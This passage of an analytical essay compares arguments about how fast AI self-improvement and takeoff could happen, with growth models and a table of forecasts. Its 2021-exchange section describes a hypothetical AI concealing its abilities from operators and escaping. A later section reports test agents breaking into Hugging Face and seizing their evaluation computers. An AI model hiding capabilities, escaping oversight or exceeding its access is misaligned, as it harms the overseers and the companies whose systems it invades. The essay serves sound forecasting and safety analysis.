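This workforce would be available as soon as one system reached expert level, before any self-improvement had taken place. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's systems do, and that every chip would be used for research, with none left to serve customers. The 20 million researchers would also often duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results, so research would speed up by much less than in proportion to their number.

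### Automated researchers

Yudkowsky and Bostrom mostly imagined one system improving itself. Recent versions of the argument are about an AI company whose research staff is mostly AI. This is closer to how companies already work, and it doesn't require any single program to understand and rewrite its own code.

"II. From AGI to Superintelligence", a chapter of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, gave an early version of the argument. Better algorithms were then roughly tripling the useful output of a given amount of compute each year, a gain of about half an order of magnitude. Aschenbrenner imagined replacing a few hundred researchers with more than 100,000 times as many automated ones. He thought they could improve algorithms by five or more orders of magnitude in a year, which would have taken ten years at the existing pace.

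*When AI starts writing itself*, from the AI news site Transformer, reports an estimate that AI progress would become two to twenty times faster, from a study based on interviews with AI researchers. The article also cites Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, who thought capabilities might rise a thousandfold in a year. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* claims that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months.

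The most widely discussed scenario is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It is a fictional month-by-month account of a leading AI company that automates coding, then the rest of AI research, with each improvement speeding up the search for the next. The story goes from an AI that codes better than the best engineers to superintelligence in less than a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged that AI research at Anthropic was speeding up several months ahead of that schedule.

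### Patel's argument from mathematics

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, when he wrote *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he had come to the fast view. He expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

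He changed his mind because of AI's progress in mathematics. By his account, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. He thinks AI improved so fast at mathematics because a computer can check the answers, which lets a model practise on a huge number of problems.

AI research has a similar advantage, since a company can measure whether a new method trains a better model with the same compute. Patel conceded that there is little evidence of AI asking deep new questions in mathematics, but argued that this matters less in AI research, where companies want methods that work even without a theory of why. His example was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier.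 A tireless researcher who knew every neighbouring field might find many such missed combinations.

He then estimated how much work an automated researcher would do. Today's AI works about ten times as fast as a person and doesn't stop for nights or weekends, so he put the total at roughly fifty times what a person does in a week. The arithmetic is about right, because a week has 168 hours and a person works about 40 of them. Working nonstop therefore gives a factor of about 4.2, and multiplying that by ten gives 42.

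Fifty times the work would not mean fifty times the progress, since an automated researcher still has to wait for training runs to finish. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects a much smaller speedup, with AI improving in one year as much as it did between GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-6 (2026), or about six years of progress. Even that would be difficult, because much of the improvement between those models came from vastly more compute. To repeat it in a year, companies would need either a similar increase in compute or software gains large enough to compensate.

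Cindy Wu, who has studied compute bottlenecks in AI research, objected that people have to define a measure before AI can improve on it. She thinks most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat. Patel answered that good measures already exist. One is how well a model predicts text it did not see in training, and another could be how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. This answer is good for training efficiency but weaker for deciding which problems are worth working on, a task at which Anthropic reported its own model was still well below human level.

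Later that month, Patel hosted a debate titled *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). In it, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, estimated the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at about 20%. Both thought either number was high enough to require a serious plan.

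### The September 2026 paper

The paper by Chan and colleagues is the most careful recent statement of the case. It has more than twenty authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern neural-network research, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into "months or less". They argue that one is possible and that governments should prepare for it, but do not predict that it will happen.

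They focus on software because a company can put a better model to work on research almost at once, whereas new chips take years to design and manufacture. As AI gets better and faster at research, it acts as a larger research workforce, which then builds better AI. They acknowledge that other technologies have also helped improve themselves, as when better chips run better chip-design tools, but they think AI differs because it could take over a growing share of all the work. Once research is fully automated, even today's efficiency gains would multiply the workforce a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

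A simple model gives this argument a timescale. Write A for the quality of the software and E for the amount of research labour:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

λ measures how strongly progress responds to extra labour, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Under full automation, doubling software quality doubles the labour, so E is proportional to A. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and it rises over time if λ is larger than β, which is equivalent to r, the returns to research, being above 1.

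Chan and colleagues use published estimates from three areas of AI research, which average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent pace of software progress in training. Progress becomes ten times as fast as today after about 8.5 doublings, which take about 17 months.

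In Bostrom's terms, resistance is falling here, with p at −0.39, so growth is singular. If the series continued past the ninth doubling, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months, ending less than two months after the paper's calculation stops. The paper acknowledges that the model must fail before then, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. The claim of a tenfold pace after 17 months is more modest, but it still requires λ and β to stay constant while the software becomes about 500 times better.

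The calculation also begins only once AI research is fully automated, and it leaves out any shortage of compute or data. The paper lists four things that could slow the loop: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time, such as training runs. It describes the evidence on compute as mixed and reports no direct evidence on how much slow processes would matter. The paper concludes that the evidence is consistent with a software explosion, which is a much weaker claim than that the evidence favours one.

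### How long each author expected it to take

Yudkowsky's shortest estimate comes from the 2008 debate, where he said that by "fast" he meant weeks or hours, not years or decades. His 2013 scenario has no overall duration, and its only figure is the laboratories' 72-hour delivery time. The other claims measure different things, so comparing the durations requires keeping track of what is supposed to happen in each.

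| Source | What is supposed to happen | Time claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers's proportionality thesis | Each generation designs a proportionately better one | None |
| Yudkowsky in 2008 | One AI becomes far more capable than anything else | Weeks or hours |
| Bostrom in 2014 | Human level to strong superintelligence | Probably minutes to days, or months to years |
| Situational Awareness | Ten years of algorithmic progress | About a year |
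| *AI 2027* | Superhuman coding to superintelligence | Less than a year |
| Davidson, in Transformer | A possible thousandfold gain in capability | A year |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Decades of scientific and technological development | Years or months |
| Patel | Progress equal to that from GPT-3 to GPT-6 | A year |
| Chan and colleagues | Years of AI progress | Months or less |
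| Chan and colleagues, simple model | Pace of progress rises tenfold | About 17 months after full automation |

Only Yudkowsky's 2008 estimate and the fast end of Bostrom's range come close to instant self-improvement. The detailed forecasts since 2024 mostly describe a very eventful year or two. Critics still tend to group these timescales together. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, describes the theory he disputes as a surge to superintelligence "in a year, months, or even days". A limit on the speed of improvement could easily rule out a takeoff that takes days without ruling out one that takes a year.

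## The argument for a gradual takeoff

Most proponents of a gradual takeoff accept that AI will help build better AI, and some expect an intelligence explosion. They disagree with Yudkowsky and Bostrom about what the world will look like just before it. They expect slightly weaker systems to be in wide use by then, so people would have seen much of what was coming. Their view is compatible with improvement loops being either bounded or unbounded.

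### Hanson on many small innovations

Hanson's case in the 2008 debate started from how economies grow. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. What an economy or a mind can do depends on a very large number of separate pieces of knowledge and technique.
2. Improvements come in all sizes, but small ones account for most of the total progress.
3. They turn up in many places and then spread, because other people buy them, copy them or find them independently.
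4. A single project can therefore outrun the rest only if it makes more improvements on its own than everyone else makes together.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the pattern with mechanical gears, which led to the steam engine, which led to the railway. Each invention gave people a starting point for the next, and industrialisation did not happen at a single moment.

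The argument depends mostly on its second step. Suppose a year's progress in AI consists of 1,000 improvements that each make systems 0.1% better. Together they make systems about 2.7 times as good. A company that finds 5% more of them than its rivals ends the year only about 5% ahead. But if the whole gain came from one discovery, the company that made it would have systems about 2.7 times as good as anyone else's until the others caught up.

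Yudkowsky rejected this step. He thought a few deep insights into how to build a mind would matter far more than the rest, whereas Hanson thought a mind's power comes mostly from how much it knows, which it accumulates piece by piece.

Hanson had brain emulations in mind, but none of the four steps requires them, and today's models do get much of their ability from training on an enormous amount of text. The third step now looks weaker. A company with a much better model can use it privately for research, and its rivals can't buy the results, so they would have to rediscover or steal them.

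### Christiano on slightly worse systems

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* relies less on economic history and more on how people develop technology. His argument has four steps:

1. For most things, it is easier to build a slightly worse version than the best version.
2. If the worse version is almost as good and many people are trying, somebody will build it first.
3. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would bring almost as much economic growth and military power.
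4. AI will therefore have transformed the world before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one.

Christiano applied the same reasoning to the improvement loop. AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is great at it, and AI that speeds up research noticeably should come before AI that speeds it up radically. He agreed that using powerful AI to develop better AI would lead to "runaway growth", but denied that this was a reason to expect a discontinuity.

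A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose it takes two years of work at the ordinary human pace to develop AI that doubles the speed of AI research, and each further doubling takes the same amount of work. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year because research now goes twice as fast, and the third takes six months. People therefore have eighteen months between the first AI that doubles the pace of research and the first that makes it eight times as fast. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Bostrom's case of falling resistance, so growth in the model is singular even though no stage is skipped.

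Bostrom pointed out that a slower takeoff leaves more time to test systems and react. The pace also affects who decides the outcome. In a gradual takeoff, many companies and states would have some influence, whereas in a sudden one, whoever builds the first such system may decide everything. How people divide their effort between policy and getting every technical detail right in advance therefore depends partly on which takeoff they expect.

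### Christiano's reply on human evolution

The step from chimpanzees to humans is awkward for this argument. Chimpanzees have most of what a human brain has, but they don't have a slightly worse version of human civilisation. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase had dramatic results.

Christiano replied that natural selection did not select for skill at science, technology or building a culture. A chimpanzee gains little from being slightly better at these. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at them could therefore go unused for millions of years, until our ancestors' circumstances made the changes worthwhile. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems and will make any easy improvement as soon as they find it. He therefore expected the usefulness of AI to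 rise much more smoothly.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares evolution to a company that has designed brilliant products for years but forgot to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. Such a jump is possible only for a company that had been strangely uninterested in profit.

In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky agreed that the path should look at least somewhat different when developers aim for general ability, and thought that systems such as GPT-3 were already broad for how shallow they were. But he thought Christiano had explained away the one case we have, human evolution, without offering a better account. Natural selection shaped human brains for chipping flint and outwitting other humans, yet the same brains can also build nuclear plants. He thought a fairly small number of genetic changes must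 have added all those skills at once, which shows that some small changes to the design of a mind make it far more general. AI developers could come across such a change.

On the evidence, Christiano has the stronger argument. If selection for the wrong thing is enough to explain the human jump, the jump is weak evidence about what happens when people select for the right thing. But his reply doesn't rule out a sudden jump. A company can notice that it lacks a sales department because everyone knows what one is. AI developers can make an easy improvement only if they know where to look for it, and the change that made human brains so general may not be obvious in advance.

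### Large jumps in past technologies

History offers more cases than evolution does. AI Impacts, the research group that Grace leads, looked for sudden jumps in 38 past technology trends. It found ten events that had clearly produced large jumps, which by her measure are those worth more than a century of earlier progress. One was the first nuclear weapon, which released far more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive.

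Some of the jumps happened when a technology crossed a threshold. In 1919 the first aeroplane to cross the Atlantic non-stop took about 16 hours, while the fastest liners needed more than four days. Aeroplanes had been faster than ships for years, but none had the range for the crossing, so their progress didn't show up in the record for crossing times. Gradual progress in AI could produce a sudden result in the same way.

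Other jumps were in features that mattered less than they seemed to. During the First World War, Germany built the Paris Gun, which fired shells about 40 kilometres into the air, roughly six times the previous record for a man-made object, but it was a poor weapon. Jumps like this barely weaken Christiano's argument, which is about things that many people are trying to improve because they are valuable. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that people often cite as a breakthrough, was not among the ten.

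AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends that might contain jumps, so the ten events it found in 38 trends don't give an unbiased rate. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to estimate a rate without that bias and got about 24%. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5%. Nuclear weapons depended on entirely new physics, and he saw nothing comparable in AI. Researchers had also been working on AI for sixty years and had probably made the easy discoveries. And a jump at about human level is a more specific prediction, and so less likely, than a jump somewhere along the way.

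The study gives gradualists moderate support, but it measures jumps in years of progress, so a jump of the same number of years is a larger change in a fast-moving field. If ships grow by 1% a year, a 100-year jump makes them 2.7 times as large, whereas if some AI ability doubles every year, a five-year jump makes it 32 times as large. A jump in AI that AI Impacts would class as small could therefore still leave people very little time to react.

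### Davidson's compute-centred model

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how long a takeoff without any discontinuity would take. His report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, was the most detailed attempt of its time to quantify the gradualist view. It predates most of the evidence on AI doing AI research, so it's now mainly of historical interest.

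Davidson defined takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. He assumed that ability depends on effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The length of the takeoff then depends on how much more effective compute the second system needs than the first, and how fast effective compute grows.

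His central guess for the gap was a factor of about 10,000. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, closing the gap would take four years. If help from AI raised the growth to a hundredfold a year, it would take two.

The model lets that growth rate change over time. Companies spend more on training as AI becomes more valuable. AI also takes over some of the work of designing chips and algorithms, so both improve faster, but the tasks that still need people limit the gain. As AI becomes able to do more of those tasks, the limit weakens and growth speeds up.

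Davidson's median estimate for the length of takeoff was about three years. He gave roughly a 25% chance that it would take less than a year and an 80% chance that it would take less than ten. He also thought that going from full automation to superintelligence would probably take less than a year. These estimates come from a model in which ability rises smoothly throughout, so even in 2023 a careful gradualist forecast left a substantial chance of a very short takeoff.

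Davidson's weakest input was the gap between the compute needed to automate a fifth of cognitive tasks and the compute needed to automate all of them. Nobody knew how large it was, so he relied on indirect evidence and judgement. If compute grew tenfold a year, a hundredfold gap would close in two years and a millionfold gap in six.

### The 2021 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano

Yudkowsky's best reply to Christiano was that the third step of Christiano's argument doesn't follow. A slightly worse AI may well come first, but it need not have almost the same effects. Yudkowsky asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth 10% as much as Amazon. No one launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used nearly all the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. The Wright brothers' prototypes weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% more slowly.

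He also described how the reasoning could fail for AI in particular. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to do nothing suspicious, because they would probably catch it, but an AI that is sure it can hide everything has no such reason. The second AI might be only a little more capable than the first and appear only hours later, so the operators would see ordinary behaviour and then a disaster, even though the AI's abilities had improved gradually.

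His third example was the improvement loop. A company might use an AI for a dozen minor experiments and then have it work on its own design. The AI produces a better version, the excited company gives the project ten times as much computing power, and the result is clever enough to hide its abilities and carry on elsewhere. Yudkowsky offered this story as a counterexample, to show that a system with nearly all of its successor's technology could have had hardly any of its successor's impact. He warned readers not to treat it as his forecast.

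Christiano's best reply relied on two generalisations, that useful technologies usually take a lot of work and that larger rewards attract more people to do that work. The Wright brothers fit these fairly well, since few people were working on powered flight and there was little money in being first. AI that speeds up AI research, by contrast, is worth an enormous amount, so companies should be willing to pay for even a modest version of it.

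Yudkowsky and Christiano therefore disagreed partly about how efficient the AI industry is. Yudkowsky thought Christiano was assuming that everyone can see the path to powerful AI and has already made the easy improvements. He thought important secrets remained and that one project might find a decisive one. Investment in AI has grown so much since 2021 that Christiano's assumption looks more plausible now. But having more competitors only makes developers less likely to miss improvements they already understand, which doesn't address Yudkowsky's concern about an improvement nobody understands yet.

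Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to turn their disagreement into a prediction, because both expected AI to keep improving before a takeoff, and Yudkowsky's view implied little about how fast it would improve in the next few years. They did give different odds on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school pupils. Christiano put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

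Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but the result is only weak evidence for his view. He gave the event a 16% chance and the other forecaster gave it 8%, so its occurrence favours him by a factor of two. If these forecasts were a fair test of their views, someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right would now give Yudkowsky about a two-in-three chance. They were a rather poor test, because the question was how soon AI would get good at mathematics, and AI could have done so quickly through either steady improvement or a sudden jump.

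### Christiano in November 2026

Christiano was never certain that takeoff would be gradual, and around the time of the exchange he put the chance of a fast one at about one in three. By November 2026 he was among the people warning most urgently that superintelligence might be close. He had also joined the OpenAI Foundation's board by then, but he gave these warnings as a private citizen.

In an interview published on 16 November (Patel, 2026), Paul Christiano gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. By superintelligence he meant systems much better than people at almost everything, which people would have very little chance of controlling. He put the risk of AI taking over within the year closer to 10% than to 1%, and thought it would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions.

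In passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano says his main short-term worry is an improvement loop in which the growing automation of AI development could rapidly increase both the amount and the quality of the labour that goes into it. He says that AI has moved "way faster than I anticipated", and that this is the most obvious error in his past predictions.

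Two recent developments had changed his mind about how fast AI could progress: how well AI systems were doing at research in mathematics and computer science, and reports from Anthropic and METR on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. He thought the data were consistent with the pace of AI progress having roughly doubled over the previous six to twelve months, even after allowing for diminishing returns and compute bottlenecks. But he also called the benchmark data very noisy, so the doubling is much less certain than one might assume from his forecast.

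A week earlier, he had given three public lectures in Toronto, which the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026) dates to 9–11 November. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that in the second he compared AI research with mathematics, where he thought a surge of AI results in October had surpassed the previous decade. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and depends more on compute, but it also gets far more investment. He said the current pace can't continue indefinitely, but there was "really no evidence" of a slowdown within the next four years. By then, if recent progress was any guide, there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything.

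All of this is consistent with his 2018 argument that mediocre self-improvement would come before great self-improvement. A doubling of the pace, if the data hold up, is about what mediocre self-improvement should look like. But he has changed his estimate of how long the stages will last. His old forecast about the world economy is harder to defend. Superintelligence within a year would leave hardly any time for world output to double over four years first, unless the economy responded slowly even to superintelligence.

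Gradualists also predicted that less dangerous incidents would come before any attempted AI takeover and serve as warnings, and there have been some. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took over the computers running their own evaluation. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, compare the incident to an attempted takeover with two steps missing, since the agents did not come to see people as obstacles or try to gain full control.

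Yudkowsky doubted in 2021 that people would act on such warnings. He pointed to Covid, which had spread in fairly predictable waves while regulators moved slowly and rich countries did not hurry to build more vaccine factories. Christiano now wants AI companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he fears, China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own systems going wrong.

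## The objection that improvement loops are bounded

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about what will come before an intelligence explosion, but both take the possibility of one seriously. Other critics doubt that an improvement loop can explode at all, or at least that it can do so quickly. Their objection has appeared in many forms since 2011, and most of them share four steps:

1. A near-instant takeoff requires a rate of improvement that rises without limit.
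2. Every improvement loop we know of has limits.
3. Present AI systems show no such rate.
4. Claims of a near-instant takeoff therefore lack support.

If the objection succeeds, people who expect a near-instant takeoff haven't given good reasons for expecting it, though they could still be right.

Step 1 requires the percentage growth rate to keep rising, which is more than a near-instant takeoff needs. To become a thousand times as capable in a day, a system has to double its capability about ten times, or once every 2.4 hours. That rate is enormous, but it can stay constant throughout the day.

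Critics can repair the step by requiring only a rate far above today's. Step 2 must then show that the limits are low enough to prevent such a rate, not only that they exist. The chain reaction in a nuclear bomb, for example, is bounded because the fuel flies apart and stops it within about a millionth of a second, but it is still an explosion.

### Three senses of "bounded"

Critics who call improvement loops bounded have had three different limits in mind:

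- A ceiling restricts how capable a system can become.
- A rate limit restricts how fast capability can grow, whatever level it has reached.
- A shortest generation time restricts how quickly one full turn of the loop can follow another.

A ceiling on AI ability prevents a near-instant takeoff only if it lies close to human level. If the ceiling were a thousand times human ability and nothing else limited self-improvement, an AI could still reach it in an afternoon.

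Now suppose there is no ceiling, but capability can't double more than once a month. A system would need ten months to become a thousand times as capable and twenty to become a million times as capable. This limit rules out a takeoff in days, but it allows one within a year.

Finally, suppose each generation takes at least a month to build but can be any amount better than the last. A thousandfold gain then takes three months if each generation is ten times as capable as the one before, and ten months if each is only twice as capable. In the second case, the minimum build time has the same effect as the rate limit. To say how long a takeoff must last, a critic therefore needs to know how much capability improves per generation as well as how long each generation takes to build.

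Two intelligence explosions could also end at very different levels of capability. Ord points out that even a perfect reasoner would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, and a self-improvement loop might stop long before producing one. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best computer physics allows, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of its compute. A loop could also stall earlier because of some weakness in the AI that started it.

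### Allen's complexity brake

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published one of the best-known versions of this objection in *MIT Technology Review*, in reply to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast computers. People could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045 because neither brain science nor AI research was speeding up as Kurzweil's date required.

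Allen and Greaves called the main obstacle the "complexity brake". The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to learn more, and the more complicated their theories become. The brake slows progress more as research advances, but it leaves open how capable a machine could eventually become. Allen and Greaves mostly used it to argue about when human-level AI would arrive, rather than how fast it would improve afterwards.

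A week later, in *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had not addressed the arguments in his 2005 book and appeared not to have read it. Against the brake, he argued that the brain must be simpler than it looks. The genome contains the brain's design but is far too small to specify every circuit separately, so the brain must repeat the same patterns many times.

AI Impacts judged that Allen's article gave too little support for its main claims to be evaluated, and wanted comparable measures of how fast brain science and AI were progressing. The argument about the brain has since become less important, because developers did not need to understand brains in detail to build systems that can do much of a researcher's work. They trained large networks on data instead. But Allen's "complexity brake" could still apply to AI research itself, since a large AI model is also a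 complicated system that is hard to improve.

### Limits from computer science

Some early contributors to the LessWrong forum based the objection on computational complexity, the study of how the work a problem requires grows with its size. Designing circuits and managing a computer's memory both involve relatives of the travelling salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. With every known method that always finds the best answer to such problems, the work grows explosively as the problem gets larger. If each extra city doubles the work, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more cities. An AI that had to solve problems like these to improve itself might gain little from large increases in speed.

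Other contributors replied that hardware and software had improved quickly for decades even though engineers faced the same problems. Engineers usually settle for a good answer instead of the best one, and a good answer is often much easier to find. The contributor who made the argument accepted that it was a reason for more research and far from a refutation. The argument also rests on unproven mathematical conjectures.

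Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, collected a much longer list of limits, many of which are ceilings. Physics restricts how much computing a given amount of matter can do. Some problems have perfect solutions, so a program that already plays checkers perfectly can't get better at it. A program that speeds up other programs can also work on its own code, but Yampolskiy expected it to gain perhaps 20% the first time, 3% the second, and soon nothing.

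Other items on the list would make improvement slower or less reliable. A system has to check that its successor is more intelligent than itself, and nobody knows how to test for intelligence above the tester's own level. Small errors might build up from one generation to the next, like mutations. As a system improved, it might also become too complicated to understand itself.

Yampolskiy also describes a result by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney about programs that rewrite themselves without outside help. Anyone with the original program could recreate its millionth version by running the rewriting process a million times. The only extra information they would need is the number one million, which takes about 20 bits to write down, so the millionth version contains at most about 20 bits more information than the first.

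But a system can become far more capable while gaining hardly any information in Mahoney's sense, so that information is a poor measure of what a program can do in a given time. DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaGo Zero started from little more than the rules of Go and became stronger than any human player by playing against itself.

Yampolskiy's informal proof that self-improvement is impossible has a similar weakness. He argues that if a program can rewrite itself and then solve a problem, the rewriting was part of its solution, so it could solve the problem all along. This argument treats anything a system could eventually do as something it can already do. For example, someone who writes a chess program that beats them was not already as good at chess as the program in any useful sense.

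Yampolskiy concluded that present systems were probably very far from the upper limits, which left "plenty of room for improvement at the top". These limits therefore do little to rule out a fast takeoff. The difficulty of testing a more intelligent successor matters more, because it could slow down every generation.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) gave a simple example of a lower ceiling. Each gain in his hypothetical system's intelligence is half the previous one, as in the sequence that Good's premises allowed, so the system never becomes more than twice as intelligent as it was at the start. Walsh still expected AI to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but he doubted that its intelligence would then grow exponentially.

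Yampolskiy answered in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) that shrinking gains can still add up without limit. His example was the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which eventually passes any number. This shows that diminishing returns don't always imply a ceiling, but it gives much weaker support for a fast takeoff, because the series grows extremely slowly. If each generation adds the next term, it takes 12,367 generations to produce a system ten times as intelligent as the first, or almost 34 years at one generation a day.

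Walsh thought one of his strongest arguments was that getting better at a task is different from getting better at improving. In 2016, neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but this had not improved the method for training them. People had made those improvements. The observation was fair at the time, but AlphaEvolve has since sped up the training of the model it runs on by 1%. That gain is small, so Walsh's distinction still matters, but it no longer marks a limit on what AI can do.

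### Loops that already exist

The objection that self-improvement loops are bounded rests mostly on examples of existing loops. Ramez Naam, a science fiction writer and former Microsoft engineer, argued in 2014 that a company such as Intel is already more capable than any one person and uses computers full of its own chips to design better chips, yet it has not pulled far ahead of the rest of the world. In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet made a similar argument about science, which produces tools and knowledge that help with further science. He thought scientific progress was roughly linear even though the people and money devoted to it had grown exponentially. He also argued that intelligence depends heavily on its surroundings and on a culture's accumulated knowledge, so a mind could not get very far by redesigning only itself.

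Yudkowsky replied to Chollet the same year. He agreed that surroundings matter, but argued that the brain must account for much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, since a chimpanzee raised among people does not become a scientist. His older point that people can't redesign their own brains applies to scientists and to Intel, whose engineers made faster chips without changing their own brains.

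This reply weakens the comparison considerably. Naam and Chollet described loops in which one of the most important parts could not improve, so they are a poor guide to a loop in which it can. But Yudkowsky had no example of such a loop either, so his reply leaves the question open.

Steve Newman's *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* (2023) added more comparisons. Teachers teach future teachers, but teaching has not become endlessly better. Species evolve, and so do the mechanisms of evolution, again without runaway progress. Newman also imagined a manufacturer that spends $10 million a year on production and puts $5 million of its profits into developing a process that is 3% more efficient. The new process saves $300,000 a year, so recovering the cost takes more than 16 years. The savings help pay for further research, but far too slowly to support an explosion.

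The numbers make Newman's point clearer than the list of examples does. A loop needs to return enough, soon enough, to make the next, larger step possible. For AI, that depends on how much extra research a better model can do, which we can't learn from the manufacturer's accounts.

Newman expected AI progress to follow an S-curve, or a series of them, in which growth looks exponential at first and then flattens as it approaches a ceiling. He also observed that no recursive process in the Earth's history has ever spiralled completely out of control, since the planet is still here. That is true, but some bounded processes have changed the planet enormously. Photosynthetic microbes, for example, spread until their waste oxygen transformed the atmosphere. Even if AI progress has a ceiling, AI might transform the world before reaching it.

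Newman did not claim to have ruled an explosion out. He thought it conceivable that superhuman AI researchers would set off rapid acceleration within months or years, and suggested four things to watch:

- how quickly AI improves compared with the growth in research spending;
- whether AI moves from routine coding to work such as improving training methods;
- how much the best models still depend on data produced by people;
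- how much it costs to run AI as it gets better.

With these signs, people can check what was a loose comparison. In 2023 Newman thought AI did little beyond routine coding. Autoresearch has since improved the training of a small model. Newman had called such a change necessary but not sufficient for a takeoff.

### Diminishing returns in equations

Naam also tried to work out how diminishing returns would affect a self-improving AI. He suggested that a more intelligent mind would be a better designer but would face a harder design problem. If each doubling of intelligence takes four times as much work as the one before, and the AI works twice as fast after each doubling, then each doubling takes twice as long as the last and intelligence grows only linearly.

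In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) made much the same argument with Bostrom's equation. He used the case in which resistance keeps pace with effort and the rate of growth approaches a constant, which is a rate limit in the strict sense. Benthall expected resistance to rise because a system would make the easiest discoveries first and then have to search longer for the rest.

He then tried to show where the resistance would come from, using prediction as his example. In Bayesian statistics, a predictor starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called its prior, and uses data to update those probabilities. Benthall identified four ways for such a system to make better predictions:

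- It could calculate its updates more accurately, but no calculation can be better than exact.
- It could calculate them faster, but only up to the maximum speed of its hardware.
- It could start with a better prior, but without data it has no way to tell which prior is better.
- It could get better data, but then it has to interact with the world.

Benthall concluded that a system could not improve very far by changing only its own software. His argument is strongest for the isolated program that Yudkowsky and Bostrom sometimes imagined. It is weaker for AI companies, which keep buying chips and collecting data. Even an isolated program may be far from its limits, because exact Bayesian calculation is impossibly slow for most interesting problems and better approximations could bring large gains. Benthall did not consider his argument decisive.

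The computer scientist Ed Felten tried to base his growth model on chess data. In a 2018 series on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, he pointed out that computer chess ratings had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the performance of chess algorithms had grown exponentially. If designing better machines were like chess, exponential growth in intelligence would produce only linear growth in design ability.

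Felten expressed this by making the rate of improvement proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. With I for intelligence, t for time and c for a constant:

dI/dt = c log I

In the long run, I grows roughly like t log t, which is barely faster than a straight line. For example, when t increases 10-fold, from 100 to 1,000, t log t increases 15-fold.

Felten's case also affects step 1 of the objection. His model has no ceiling, and the rate dI/dt rises without limit, yet nothing like an explosion follows. A rate that rises without limit is therefore not enough for a near-instant takeoff. A rising percentage rate isn't necessary either, as the system that doubles every 2.4 hours shows. How fast the rate rises, and from what starting point, matters more than whether it is bounded.

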